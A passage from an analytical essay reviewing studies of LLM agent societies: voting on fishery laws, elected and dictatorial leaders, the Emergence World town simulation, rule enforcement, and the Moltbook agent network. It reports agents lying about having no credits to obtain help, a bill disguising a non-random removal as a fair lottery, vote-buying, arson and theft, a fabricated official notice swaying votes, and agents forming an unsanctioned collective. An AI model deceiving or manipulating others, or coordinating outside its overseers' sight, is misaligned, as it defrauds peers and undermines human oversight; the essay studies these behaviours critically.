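In the fatal setting, laws made almost no difference. One of 40 groups with laws stayed intact, and no group without laws did. In a third setting, where the lake could only just feed all five agents if they saved early, two of 40 groups stayed intact with laws and two of 40 without.

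### Why exile laws failed

Removing one agent early would have saved the other four in the fatal setting. The agents often proposed exile but hardly ever voted for it. Across all three settings, they made 2,171 valid proposals:

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch cap | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
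| Exile, with nobody removed yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Across all versions of the experiment, 98% of exile laws named no agent in the code and instead gave a criterion, such as failing to reach seven fish. The test run then showed which agents met the criterion. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own exile bills 85% of the time when the ballot named a peer and 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. Seven of the eight models showed the same tendency.

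Many bills also went much further than was needed to protect the lake. Of the 118 bills in the fatal setting that named a victim, 91 would have removed two or more agents, often including the bill's own author. The agents that a bill would have removed voted for it 6% of the time, and even those it would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time.

Only one of those 91 bills passed. It removed four of the five agents, and three of those four voted for it. The agent that wrote the bill had described the selection as a fair lottery, but the program sorted agents by how long they had been in the game. If all five had been there from the start, the sort would have left their order unchanged, and the first agent on the list would have kept its place. No agent starved, so this group counts as the only intact one in the fatal setting.

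Exile seems less useful when it is delayed. All seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds stayed intact, compared with one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later. But the numbers are small, and groups that acted early may have been better run in other ways.

### The same removal on a different ballot

To find out what voters objected to, Rehm put a law from one of the games to agents in separate one-off votes. The law caps catches when fish run low and removes any agent that cannot reach seven fish. In one version, the law took effect at once, and the ballot named the agent it would remove. In another, it would take effect only if the stock fell to 10, so the ballot listed no immediate effects. The first version won 8.3% of votes and the second won 54.7%.

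These are shares of individual votes, and a majority rule magnifies the difference. If five agents voted independently at those rates, the first version would pass about 0.5% of the time and the second about 59%. But copies of one model do not vote independently. Haiku 4.5 voted against the first version all 60 times and for the second all 60 times.

A follow-up separated the timing from the name:

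| | Removes another agent, unnamed | Removes another agent, named | Removes the voter, unnamed | Removes the voter, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 16.0% | 14.8% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| If the stock falls to 10 | 56.1% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 15.3% |

Delay raised approval far more than leaving out the name did. A name mattered mainly when it was the voter's own, which suggests that voters were moved more by self-interest than by concern for a victim. Even without a name, voters could have worked out who was at risk, because the ballot showed each agent's catch.

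Most voters noticed the removal, since two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned it in their reasons. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, more voters mentioned it and approval fell, but the delayed version still won 35.4% against 4.2%.

Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. That may be too strong, because a delayed removal is also a milder penalty. Agents passed 66 delayed exile laws in the games, and only 24 were followed by a removal, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. A voter can reasonably prefer a penalty that may never apply. The effect of including the voter's own name is harder to justify, because the name does not change what the law does.

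### A dictator, a treasury and more time to think

Rehm also tried three changes in the fatal setting:

| Version | Intact groups | Average number alive at the end | Exile laws passed that named a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 of 40 | 0.45 | 2 of 118 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | 0.82 | 12 of 93 |
| One agent decides alone | 6 of 40 | 0.47 | 13 of 13 |
| Majority vote, with 100 units in the treasury | 11 of 40 | 1.40 | 0 of 15 |

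Extended reasoning and the treasury each saved 11 groups. With extended reasoning, all 11 survived by shrinking, whereas ten of the 11 with the treasury kept all five members. The lake falls 7 fish short in each of the last nine rounds, so a well-managed group needs only 63 of the treasury's 100 units. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the units, and only three of the eight models ever did so well enough to keep all five members.

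The dictator could pass any valid exile law, and the software would not let a law remove the dictator. No vote can remove such a ruler in Gafni's model either, but most of the dictators here ended up with an empty lake. They enacted 3.3 laws per game, fewer than the 3.7 under majority vote and far fewer than the 10.6 with extended reasoning. The low success rate may therefore be due more to how few laws these agents passed than to one-agent rule.

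### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight agents elected a leader before each of up to six harvests. Four agents were candidates and wrote agendas, and the other four voted. All eight saw the winning agenda before fishing, but each still chose its own catch.

The researchers' prompts gave the candidates different values. An altruist wanted the group to do well even at its own expense, and a prosocial candidate cared about the group while also valuing its own catch. An individualist cared mainly about its own catch, and a competitive candidate also wanted the others to get less. The voters had neutral instructions. The table gives results for GPT-4o when the prompts encouraged honesty:

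| Leadership | Total catch | Harvests survived | Groups that survived all six | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.78 |
| Permanent, individualist | 165 | 3.2 | 40% | 0.76 |
| Permanent, altruist | 182 | 5.2 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% | 0.79 |

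Faulkner and colleagues found that, across all their experiments, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more than groups without leaders and 17% more than groups with permanent leaders. The 17% figure overstates the benefit of elections, because the average for permanent leaders includes groups that could not replace a competitive leader. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than the average for groups with elected leaders here, in the same groups when the prompts allowed deception, and in groups of 20 agents running GPT-4.1. Elections are therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which candidates to trust.

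The voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes. But losing an election did not reduce a candidate's catch. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive one took 11.5 fish per harvest, while the prosocial and altruistic ones took 4.7 each. The average sustainable share was 6.25. The leaderless groups had no competitive or altruistic members, so comparing them with the groups that held elections does not isolate the effect of having a leader.

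Besides its agenda, a leader had the advantage of seeing the true catches before anyone else. It also wrote the report that opened the discussion, so it could hide its own overfishing until its rivals saw the figures and could then expose it.

### Rulers who move last

Faulkner and colleagues' leaders could only persuade. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents real power over the pool, which held up to 120 units and doubled after each round. In each round, an agent earned one point for every three units it took, plus a quarter of whatever was left in the pool. The averages below cover six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3:

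| Powers of the fourth agent | Runs that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Same as the others | 90% |
| Moves last, with the same limit of 30 units | 47% |
| Moves last and may take everything left | 23% |
| The same, and announces the size of the pool, truthfully or not | 13% |

Many of the rulers did badly along with the other agents. If the other three take nothing, a king that takes all 120 units earns 40 points once, while a king that takes nothing earns 30 points every round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what they found, and the pool collapsed in the first round. The four agents together earned 42 points, compared with 1,032 when they had equal powers. In surviving runs of GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient self-interested ruler would.

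### Voting on a norm without knowing the payoffs

GovSim's agents know exactly how the lake's fish stock regrows. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information from their agents, who had to infer from experience how fishing affected the stock and their own wealth. At the end of each round, each agent proposed a norm in about a sentence, and the group voted for one. The winning norm appeared in every agent's next instructions. Agents could also pay to punish a peer, and they read how some of the others had fared, so they could imitate those who were doing well.

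The researchers tested groups with the vote, with information about peers, with both, and with neither. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups with only the information about peers lasted 18. Groups with only the vote lasted 27 rounds, and those with selfish initial instructions lasted 38. The overall average implies about 23 rounds for groups with both.

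So the vote helped, and imitation may have undone part of the benefit, because the agent that looks most successful in a selfish group may be the one overfishing. But the vote did not help every model. GPT-4o's groups lasted only 17 rounds with the vote alone, while the other two models' groups in this test averaged 32.

Too much restraint could be harmful here as well. Where fish grew back quickly, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic instructions caught so few fish that they starved.

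### Penalties that cost the voters nothing

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules from an outside optimiser. One of its three settings was a game with six players, all running GPT-OSS-120B. Each player received 10 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players, so a player got back only 0.25 of each token it contributed. A player could also spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Every ten rounds, the game eliminated the poorest player.

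In one version, the players started with no rules and voted on amendments every ten rounds, without debate. In another, a search program wrote the rules beforehand, revising them over 30 steps and testing them in simulated games. Its three final rules required players to contribute all 10 tokens, pay 1 token to punish someone who contributed less, and announce that they would contribute fully.

The researchers then changed the multiplier without telling the search program. Their score combines productivity, survival and lack of conflict, and can reach about 0.6:

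| Value to the group of each contributed token | No rules | Players' own rules | Optimiser's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

In the last row, every contribution destroys value, but the optimiser's rules still require players to contribute everything. The players' own rules did better there because the players could see the new conditions.

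Across all three settings, none of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed paying to punish a peer, but 29 adopted penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for members that contributed too little. Niranjani and colleagues stress the first result and see a reluctance to legislate sanctions against one's own members. Their tally suggests a narrower reluctance, because the players were willing to penalise one another but left the work and the expense to "the overseer" or to an automatic process. No such process existed in this experiment, so the penalties had no force. In Rehm's fishery the software did enforce the laws, and agents there passed more than a third of the catch caps they proposed.

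It is also unclear how much the optimiser's punishment rule contributed to its success. The researchers recorded no spending on punishment in any run of this game. Either the threat of punishment was enough to make the players contribute, or they simply obeyed the instruction to contribute everything.

### More influence than one vote

Agents with equal votes can differ widely in how much of the law they write. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had ten different models propose rules for legal disputes about AI and vote on them, one vote each. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the winning rule in 21 of 120 rounds, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 each did so once. A quarter of the rounds had no winner. No software carried out the rules, so the experiment measures which models can win votes, but not whether their rules were good.

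When Hota and Jokinen instead used five copies of one model, agents voted for their own proposals much more often. Llama 2 did so 87% of the time and Qwen3 74%, while no model exceeded 44% in the mixed groups. The scoring rewarded this behavior. A winner got 10 points and the others nothing, while a tie gave everyone 5. If all five agents vote for themselves, the group gets 25 points per round, compared with 10 when one agent wins, but no law ever passes. An agent that switches its vote gives another agent the win and gets nothing, so it is a Nash equilibrium for all five to vote for themselves.

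Hota and Jokinen also report that early proposals had an advantage, especially among copies of one model. The rule from the first round's proposer eventually prevailed in 25% of the single-model runs and 12% of the mixed runs. Most of that difference comes from group size, because the single-model groups had five agents and the mixed groups had ten, so the rates expected by chance are 20% and 10%.

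Whoever writes the voters' instructions can have far more influence than any drafter. Rehm asked agents whether they would accept their own removal from a lake that could not feed all five of them. Without further guidance, 34% of votes were in favour. Support rose to 91% with a note that praised sacrifice for the community and promised that it would be rewarded, and fell to 2.5% with a note telling agents to put their own survival first. A note saying that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning cut support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points, nearly three times as much as a note saying that the removed agent would not survive for long. The proposed removal met none of the stated conditions, so voters who rejected it were following the rules, and the larger effect need not mean that they cared little about the peer's survival.

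False information also changed votes. In a separate test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash vote to remove an agent from a lake with plenty of fish. The most effective message was a fake official correction, which said that the lake could not feed everyone and that the agent had agreed to leave and would receive support. It raised approval from 3 of 40 votes to 37. An agent that controlled official announcements could sway votes this way without voting itself.

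Control of the agenda, meaning which proposals come to a vote and in what order, can matter just as much. Suppose three agents rank a catch cap, a tax and an exile law as follows:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cap | Tax | Exile |
| B | Tax | Exile | Cap |
| C | Exile | Cap | Tax |

By two votes to one, the cap beats the tax, the tax beats exile and exile beats the cap. If the group first chooses between the tax and exile and then votes between the winner and the cap, the cap wins, so agent A would choose that order. With a different order, B could get the tax or C could get exile, provided everyone votes honestly. In Rehm's games, every agent could propose one law per round and none controlled the order of business. Rehm lists agenda control among the features still to test.

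## Emergence World, a simulated town that governs itself

Agents in a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI can make laws about almost anything, including who stays alive, whereas the fishing groups made laws about a single resource. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports on five copies of the town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same ten roles, such as resource strategist and conflict mediator.

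Each agent loses energy constantly and dies when its energy runs out. Recharging uses credits, and each agent starts with three. Every few days the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant of more credits. They can also give credits to one another or steal up to ten at a time.

The instructions describe violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme criminal act. But the instructions also tell agents that they can raise their influence by punching or intimidating others. Agents can report crimes at the town's police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues later examined the logs and found that nobody ever acted on a report, so the written rules were not enforced.

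An earlier simulation, Project Sid, was much bigger, with up to about 1,000 agents. The company Altera ran it in the game Minecraft in 2024, and the agents took on specialised jobs, paid taxes and spread a religion. According to Akkil and colleagues, it covered only four hours, used models from one company and had no votes that could permanently change the world. In Emergence World, a vote can amend the constitution, move credits, add a tool or permanently remove an agent.

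### What it takes to pass a law

A proposal needs 70% approval, but Akkil and colleagues give two versions of the rule. Their description of the platform counts only eligible agents who are present at the town hall. The town's constitution counts all agents, and treats the proposer as a vote in favour. Either way, the number of agents counted determines how many can block a law:

| Agents counted | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
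|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Two votes out of three are only 67%, so when three agents remain, each has a veto.

If only the agents present count, four votes at a town hall meeting of five could bind all ten agents, and supporters of a law would benefit from calling the vote while its opponents are elsewhere. If all agents count, staying away has the same effect as voting against. The Claude town seems to have used the second rule, since proposals there passed once six agents had joined the proposer.

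Agents can also vote to remove another agent, so a large enough group could shrink the electorate. Seven agents could expel the other three one at a time. Five of the remaining seven could then expel two more, and so on until three were left. The process would stop there, because removing one of the three would require that agent's own vote. Gafni's model also has a stopping point at a committee of three. Akkil and colleagues report no such purge.

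Agents in Emergence World can vote only at the town hall, and a burning building keeps everyone out for four hours. If the town hall burns like other buildings, a single agent can delay a law by setting fire to it, even though the agent would need three allies to defeat the law in a vote.

### Five towns with the same constitution

| Town | Alive at the end | Votes on proposals | Share in favour | Articles added to the constitution | Gini coefficient of credits |
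|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 332 | 98% | 32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini | 10 | Moderate number | Between 55% and 85% | 12 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | Most of any town | Near 55% | 15 | 0.59 |
| Grok | 0 | Few | High | 0 | None |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | None | 0 | None |

The Claude agents voted on 58 proposals and cast about seven votes against, an approval rate of 98%. Akkil and colleagues describe approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, and the agents' instructions had warned them not to vote for everything. The approval rate may slightly understate disagreement, because a proposal passed automatically on its sixth additional vote, so up to three agents could stay silent each time without affecting the rate.

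On the first day, the Claude town passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents. Akkil and colleagues call this spontaneous, but Flora, the agent that proposed the tax, had instructions to push for taxes and make inactivity expensive. Under the original constitution, agents without tangible results already lost their say over resources. The idea for the tax therefore came largely from the researchers, though the agents agreed to it. Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them.

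In the GPT-5-mini town, agents made proposals but nobody voted on them, and all ten agents died within seven days. Grants also depended on votes, so if the agents didn't vote on grants either, nobody could have earned new credits.

The Grok town lasted about four days and had 183 crimes, according to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's blog post about the study. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that the deaths in the logs appear to come from lost energy rather than from agents killing one another, and that some agents died while they still had credits to recharge with. The Gemini town had 683 crimes, and all ten of its agents survived.

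The mixed town was close to deadlock. Proposals averaged 55% support, well short of the 70% needed to pass, so most votes probably changed nothing. Seven agents died. The survivors, apparently including both Claude agents, then tried to add a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors wrote Lux a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Unlike in Rehm's fishery, a language model carried out the town's decisions, and passing a law did not guarantee that it took effect.

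Any one of the three survivors could block a law, but with a fourth member, it would have taken two. Each survivor who voted for Lux was therefore voting to give up its own veto. According to the welcome letter, a related benefit is that four members can tolerate a faulty or dishonest one better than three can.

### One rich survivor

The Gini coefficients in the table understate how unequal the mixed town was. Akkil and colleagues included only living agents, and the highest possible coefficient is 0.67 for three agents but 0.9 for ten. For three agents, the coefficient is two thirds of the gap between the richest and the poorest, divided by the total credits. The mixed town's coefficient of 0.59 therefore means that this gap was about 88% of all credits, so one of the three survivors must have held around nine tenths of them.

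So the survivors had equal power over legislation but very unequal means of staying alive. The poorer two could block any law, but they could not pass one to redistribute credits without the rich one's consent. They could still ask for help, and the mixed town had the most voluntary giving, at 4.4 credits per agent per day, compared with 1.4 in the Gemini town and 0.8 in the Claude town. Because wealth came partly from grants that agents awarded by vote, popular agents could gain credits and could then try to use them to win votes.

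### Votes for sale

Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers to pay someone to harm a third agent. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers in all five towns against records of payments, votes and actions, and verified only two vote trades and no completed bribes.

In one of the two trades, Flora and Genome, another agent in the Grok town, voted for each other's proposals without exchanging any credits. In the other, an agent in the mixed town received credits for its vote but returned them, saying its support was "not for sale".

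The number may be low more because deals were hard to enforce than because the agents were honest. A seller who is paid first can keep the money and vote as it likes, while a buyer who gets the vote first has no further reason to pay. A mediator like the one in Ng and Shen's marketplace could solve this, but the town had none. Vote-buying was also expensive. A proposer needed six more votes, which even at one credit each would cost twice an agent's starting balance. In the Claude town, nearly everything passed, so proposers had little reason to buy votes.

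A vote-for-vote trade is easier to sustain because each agent can see how the other voted and can refuse to cooperate next time. It also needs no savings. If agents in a longer-lived town learn to trade votes, I expect most trades to take this form.

### False claims of poverty

Angelo (2026) reported the results for *Fortune* in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The headline is right about crime, since the Claude town had none, but that town also had the most confirmed lies. An agent would say that it had no credits and was about to shut down, and ask others to send it one, when records showed that it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

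These lies exploit a norm of helping agents in need. If other agents believe the lies, the liars gain credits, and generous agents may become less willing to help someone who is really about to die. It is unclear whether the lies broke a rule. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the town's explicit prohibitions, but the prohibitions they reproduce cover only violence, theft and arson.

The evidence that agents lied is more reliable than the ranking of the towns by number of false claims. One false claim sent to five agents counts as five, and the 29 flagged actions in the Claude town came from only about six episodes. Eleven of the 29 belonged to experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see whether others would believe them, and Akkil and colleagues left these out of their count of 18 false claims. The Claude agents also had more time to lie. Ten agents made those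 18 claims over 15 days, or 0.12 per agent per day. The Grok agents made four in at most 40 agent-days, or at least 0.10 per agent per day.

A shorter study would have missed the problem, because the model that searched the logs for violations flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day. The model also made many mistakes elsewhere, such as labelling true reports of theft as fabrications. Akkil and colleagues could confirm 12 of its 28 deception flags in the mixed town. Ten of those 12 involved Gemini agents and none involved Claude agents. The four flags against Claude agents were all for honest offers of credits for votes.

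### Did Claude agents learn to steal?

Emergence AI's blog post said that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from others to compete or survive. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reported this suggestion as a finding that Claude agents had learned to steal and intimidate to survive.

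By the paper's figures, the two Claude agents in the mixed town, Kade and Lovely, committed only 3 violations in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three on the tenth day, threatening Flora once and stealing credits from it twice. Flora, an agent that ran on Gemini, had already burned Kade's home and the library twice each.

This looks like retaliation rather than a new habit of stealing. Since nobody acted on crime reports, an agent that wanted an arsonist punished had to do it itself. Kade's thefts may have been a crude punishment, although Kade also gained from them.

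The figures also don't clearly show that living in a mixed town changed Claude agents' behaviour. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If the other nine agents there were about as active, the town had roughly 18,000 actions. At a rate of one such episode per 8,168 actions, we would expect about two there, but there would be none about 11% of the time by chance. Also, no one in the Claude town had burned anyone's home.

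Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, or 91%. The rates by model were:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

The largest change is the drop for Grok. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but elsewhere they describe the Claude pair in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since eight of the ten agents together committed only 21 violations. However, the three Grok agents in the mixed town held only three of the ten roles, so some of the drop may be due to which roles they had.

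The company's blog post gives a higher total of 352 crimes for the mixed town, and the paper does not explain the difference. The two sources may count intimidation differently.

### An alliance and a removal vote

Huxiu also reports that two Gemini agents in the mixed town formed an alliance, took power, burned public buildings and then fell out. In Emergence AI's account, Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was the only act left that "preserves coherence".

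The paper doesn't mention the takeover or the removal vote. It confirms that Flora and Mira were behind most of the violence, but two agents can commit many crimes without coordinating, and crimes alone do not put them in charge. In a town of ten, two votes can neither pass nor block a law. Two votes can block a law only when six or fewer agents are counted, because the others have died or are absent. If the pair had power before then, it probably came from arson.

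The story of the removal vote is at least consistent with the rules. If only three agents count towards the vote, an agent can be removed only if it votes for its own removal. In a larger group, the others can remove an agent without its vote, and its own vote decides the result only if they are one vote short. Neither account gives the number of agents voting.

### How much one run can tell

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each. They describe the results as illustrations and make no statistical claims about the models. They chose cheap models because the simulations were long, so the results do not rank the four companies' best models, either at the time or today. The project's code page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, announces a second season with larger models, including Claude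 Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4.

The company built the town, wrote the roles, chose the measures and assigned the labels. Some labels do not match its own definitions. Akkil and colleagues define a town as collapsed if fewer than half its agents are operational before the end. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both meet that definition, but the paper labels one "dysfunction" and the other "complexity". The company also uses the results to argue for formally verified safety systems. Such systems may well be a good idea, but that conclusion does not follow from five runs without any enforcement.

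Chance alone can change a town considerably. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and ran it three times with the same model and no enforcement, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33.

### The same town with enforcement

Emergence AI has not published the program that runs the town, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues reconstructed it from the released instructions and logs. Their November 2026 study, *Guardrails Between Agents*, used only Grok agents, which ran on a newer model than in the original town. The reconstructed town was smaller, with 39 tools instead of more than 120, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. They first compared two ways an honest host could enforce the rules, blocking crimes before they happen and punishing them afterwards, and then tested a cheating host.

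With blocking, the agents committed no crimes in eight runs, but one of the towns still collapsed because agents ran out of energy. This supports the view that crime did not cause the original Grok town to collapse. In another version, agents could commit a limited number of each type of crime. In one run they used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching, so a ban has to cover every kind of harm that agents might switch to.

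Punishment did much less. Under one system, a report led to punishment only some of the time, at rates based on how often police in New South Wales solve each type of crime. Under the other, a signed record of every action proved any accurate report. The table gives total crimes over five runs. In the first experiment, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and in the second they could do so from anywhere:

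| Enforcement | First experiment, all crimes | By agents other than Anchor | Second experiment, all crimes | By agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 154 | 28 |
| Punishment, proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 118 | 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The first experiment ran for three simulated days and the second for two, so the totals are not directly comparable between them.

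One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its role, copied from the original town, told it to create conflict, including through physical confrontations. In the second experiment it received 54 of the 57 punishments, and the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as further conflict, which its role told it to seek. A sanction deters an agent only if it takes away something the agent wants more than the crime. The role does not fully explain the crimes, because a Gemini agent played Anchor in the original mixed town and committed just 3 of the 237 violations.

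The other agents did commit fewer crimes when punishment was more certain. Part of the drop may be due to their instructions, which stated either that reports might be proved or that they always would be. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test the effect of the instructions separately from that of the punishment itself.

Even an agent that weighed gains against losses might have kept committing crimes. Intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210, so the agent would lose influence on average only if more than 80/210, or 38%, of crimes led to punishment. Agents reported about a third of crimes in the second experiment, so even certain proof was not quite enough to reach that threshold. With the 49% chance of proof for intimidation in the other system, agents would have had to report 78% of crimes to reach it.

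Victims also had good reason not to report crimes, because they risked revenge. In the first experiment, agents committed 61 crimes against others who had reported them. A self-interested victim would weigh that risk against the benefit of reporting, which mostly goes to everyone else. Ye and Steinhardt's system avoided such revenge by hiding who had filed a report, but anonymity could also protect agents that lie about their rivals.

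Blocking avoids the need for reports, but only for actions that software can recognise, such as a punch or a theft. The software cannot detect that an agent is lying when it says it has no credits unless it also checks the agent's balance, and it cannot stop two agents from agreeing in conversation to vote for each other's laws.

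## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a public website that opened on 28 January 2026 and works like Reddit. AI agents post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote, while people may only watch. Votes only affect how prominently posts appear, whereas the agents in Emergence World's ten-agent towns passed laws by formal vote. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. Few of them were active. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found about 120,000 agents that had posted or commented in data up to 9 March. It also mentions that Meta had taken an interest in Moltbook as an investor.

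Agents typically reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on the owner's computer and carries out tasks with a language model. Joining works as follows:

1. The agent gets a file of instructions from Moltbook and registers an account.
2. A person confirms the account by email and with a post on X.
3. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. It looks at recent posts, may comment on one and may write one of its own.

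The files offer no payment or other reward. Many agents therefore seem to take part only because they are instructed to, so Moltbook is a weak test of how self-interested agents behave. The clearest exceptions are agents that create and promote cryptocurrency tokens.

A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the site uses scores to rank posts. An agent's karma is a running total of the approval it has received. Agents rarely downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3.16 million upvotes on posts and only 19,340 downvotes, or 0.6% of the total, compared with 10–20% on Reddit. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% had no upvotes.

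### How far people steer the accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agents to 106,916 owner accounts on X, nearly all of which had exactly one agent, and concluded that nobody was running agents in bulk. This doesn't follow, because one person could have opened many of the accounts. About 71% of them had no description and no picture of their own, and the typical one had no followers.

Some "agents" may also have been people. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a security flaw, which implied that Moltbook then had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person was using an account. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ning Li that used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity. Li found that people had started many of the episodes that made the site famous.

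Moltbook itself steers agents through its instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the files to find six changes, and compared behaviour before and after each. Four of the changes were:

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on new agents (8 February) | Actions on an agent's first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Ban on token promotion in the "general" community (14 February) | Token posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
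| A puzzle to solve before a post appears, and looser advice on following others (25 February) | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| New checklist, with advice not to post just because time has passed (about 1 March) | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to firm limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice, and that the instruction files explain most of what happens on the site. The limits on new agents clearly worked. The evidence for the rest is weaker, because there was no comparison group and other things were changing too. After the ban, the share of token posts in the general community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because agents were posting less of everything. The March checklist made answering comments on its own posts an agent's first priority, but the share of discussions that the post's author joined went from 13.1% to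 12.7%. The data cover only four days after that change, which may be too few to show an effect.

The files did supply at least one convention, which was to post in the general community. Every example post in the files went there, as did 63% of all posts. The site's designers had given agents an obvious place to meet, so they did not have to work one out.

The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had formed an unsanctioned collective outside Moltbook in July 2026.

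### Templates and complaints

The best evidence that Moltbook has norms comes from Feng and colleagues, who combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents in the site's first month. They grouped posts with similar meanings in each of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. They then used a language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. The model classified 406 of the 861 groups (47%) as following one, and 130 of the communities (69%) had at least one such group.

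To check the model's labels, Feng and colleagues used posts made through mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens on Moltbook. These posts all contain a recognisable piece of code. The groups that the model had labelled as token posts consisted almost entirely of such posts, and the other groups contained almost none. The model can therefore recognise a template, but a template is not necessarily a norm. Agents may write alike because they run on similar models or copy the same example, without caring whether others conform.

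The agents' disapproval of token posts is better evidence. These posts made up 57% of the dataset, with 356,389 on 9 February alone. Of 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 47 received them. Agents in the 160 communities wrote 886 different posts discussing the tokens, of which 217 objected openly and another 88 complained more mildly. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had both received token posts and discussed them, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed the tokens but had received none.

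Unlike the apple-picking agents, Moltbook's agents can complain when others break a rule, and some do. But 305 complaints are very few compared with almost 600,000 token posts, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether they made anyone stop posting tokens. An agent also has a selfish reason to complain, since spam makes its own posts harder to find.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that agents enforce norms. Downvotes were rare, and a program detected comments contradicting the posts they answered in only 0.01% of cases. Neither measure would pick up a complaint in a separate post. The program also probably missed a lot of disagreement. The researchers found insults, harassment or similar abuse in 3.1% of posts and comments, and open disagreement is unlikely to be 300 times rarer than abuse.

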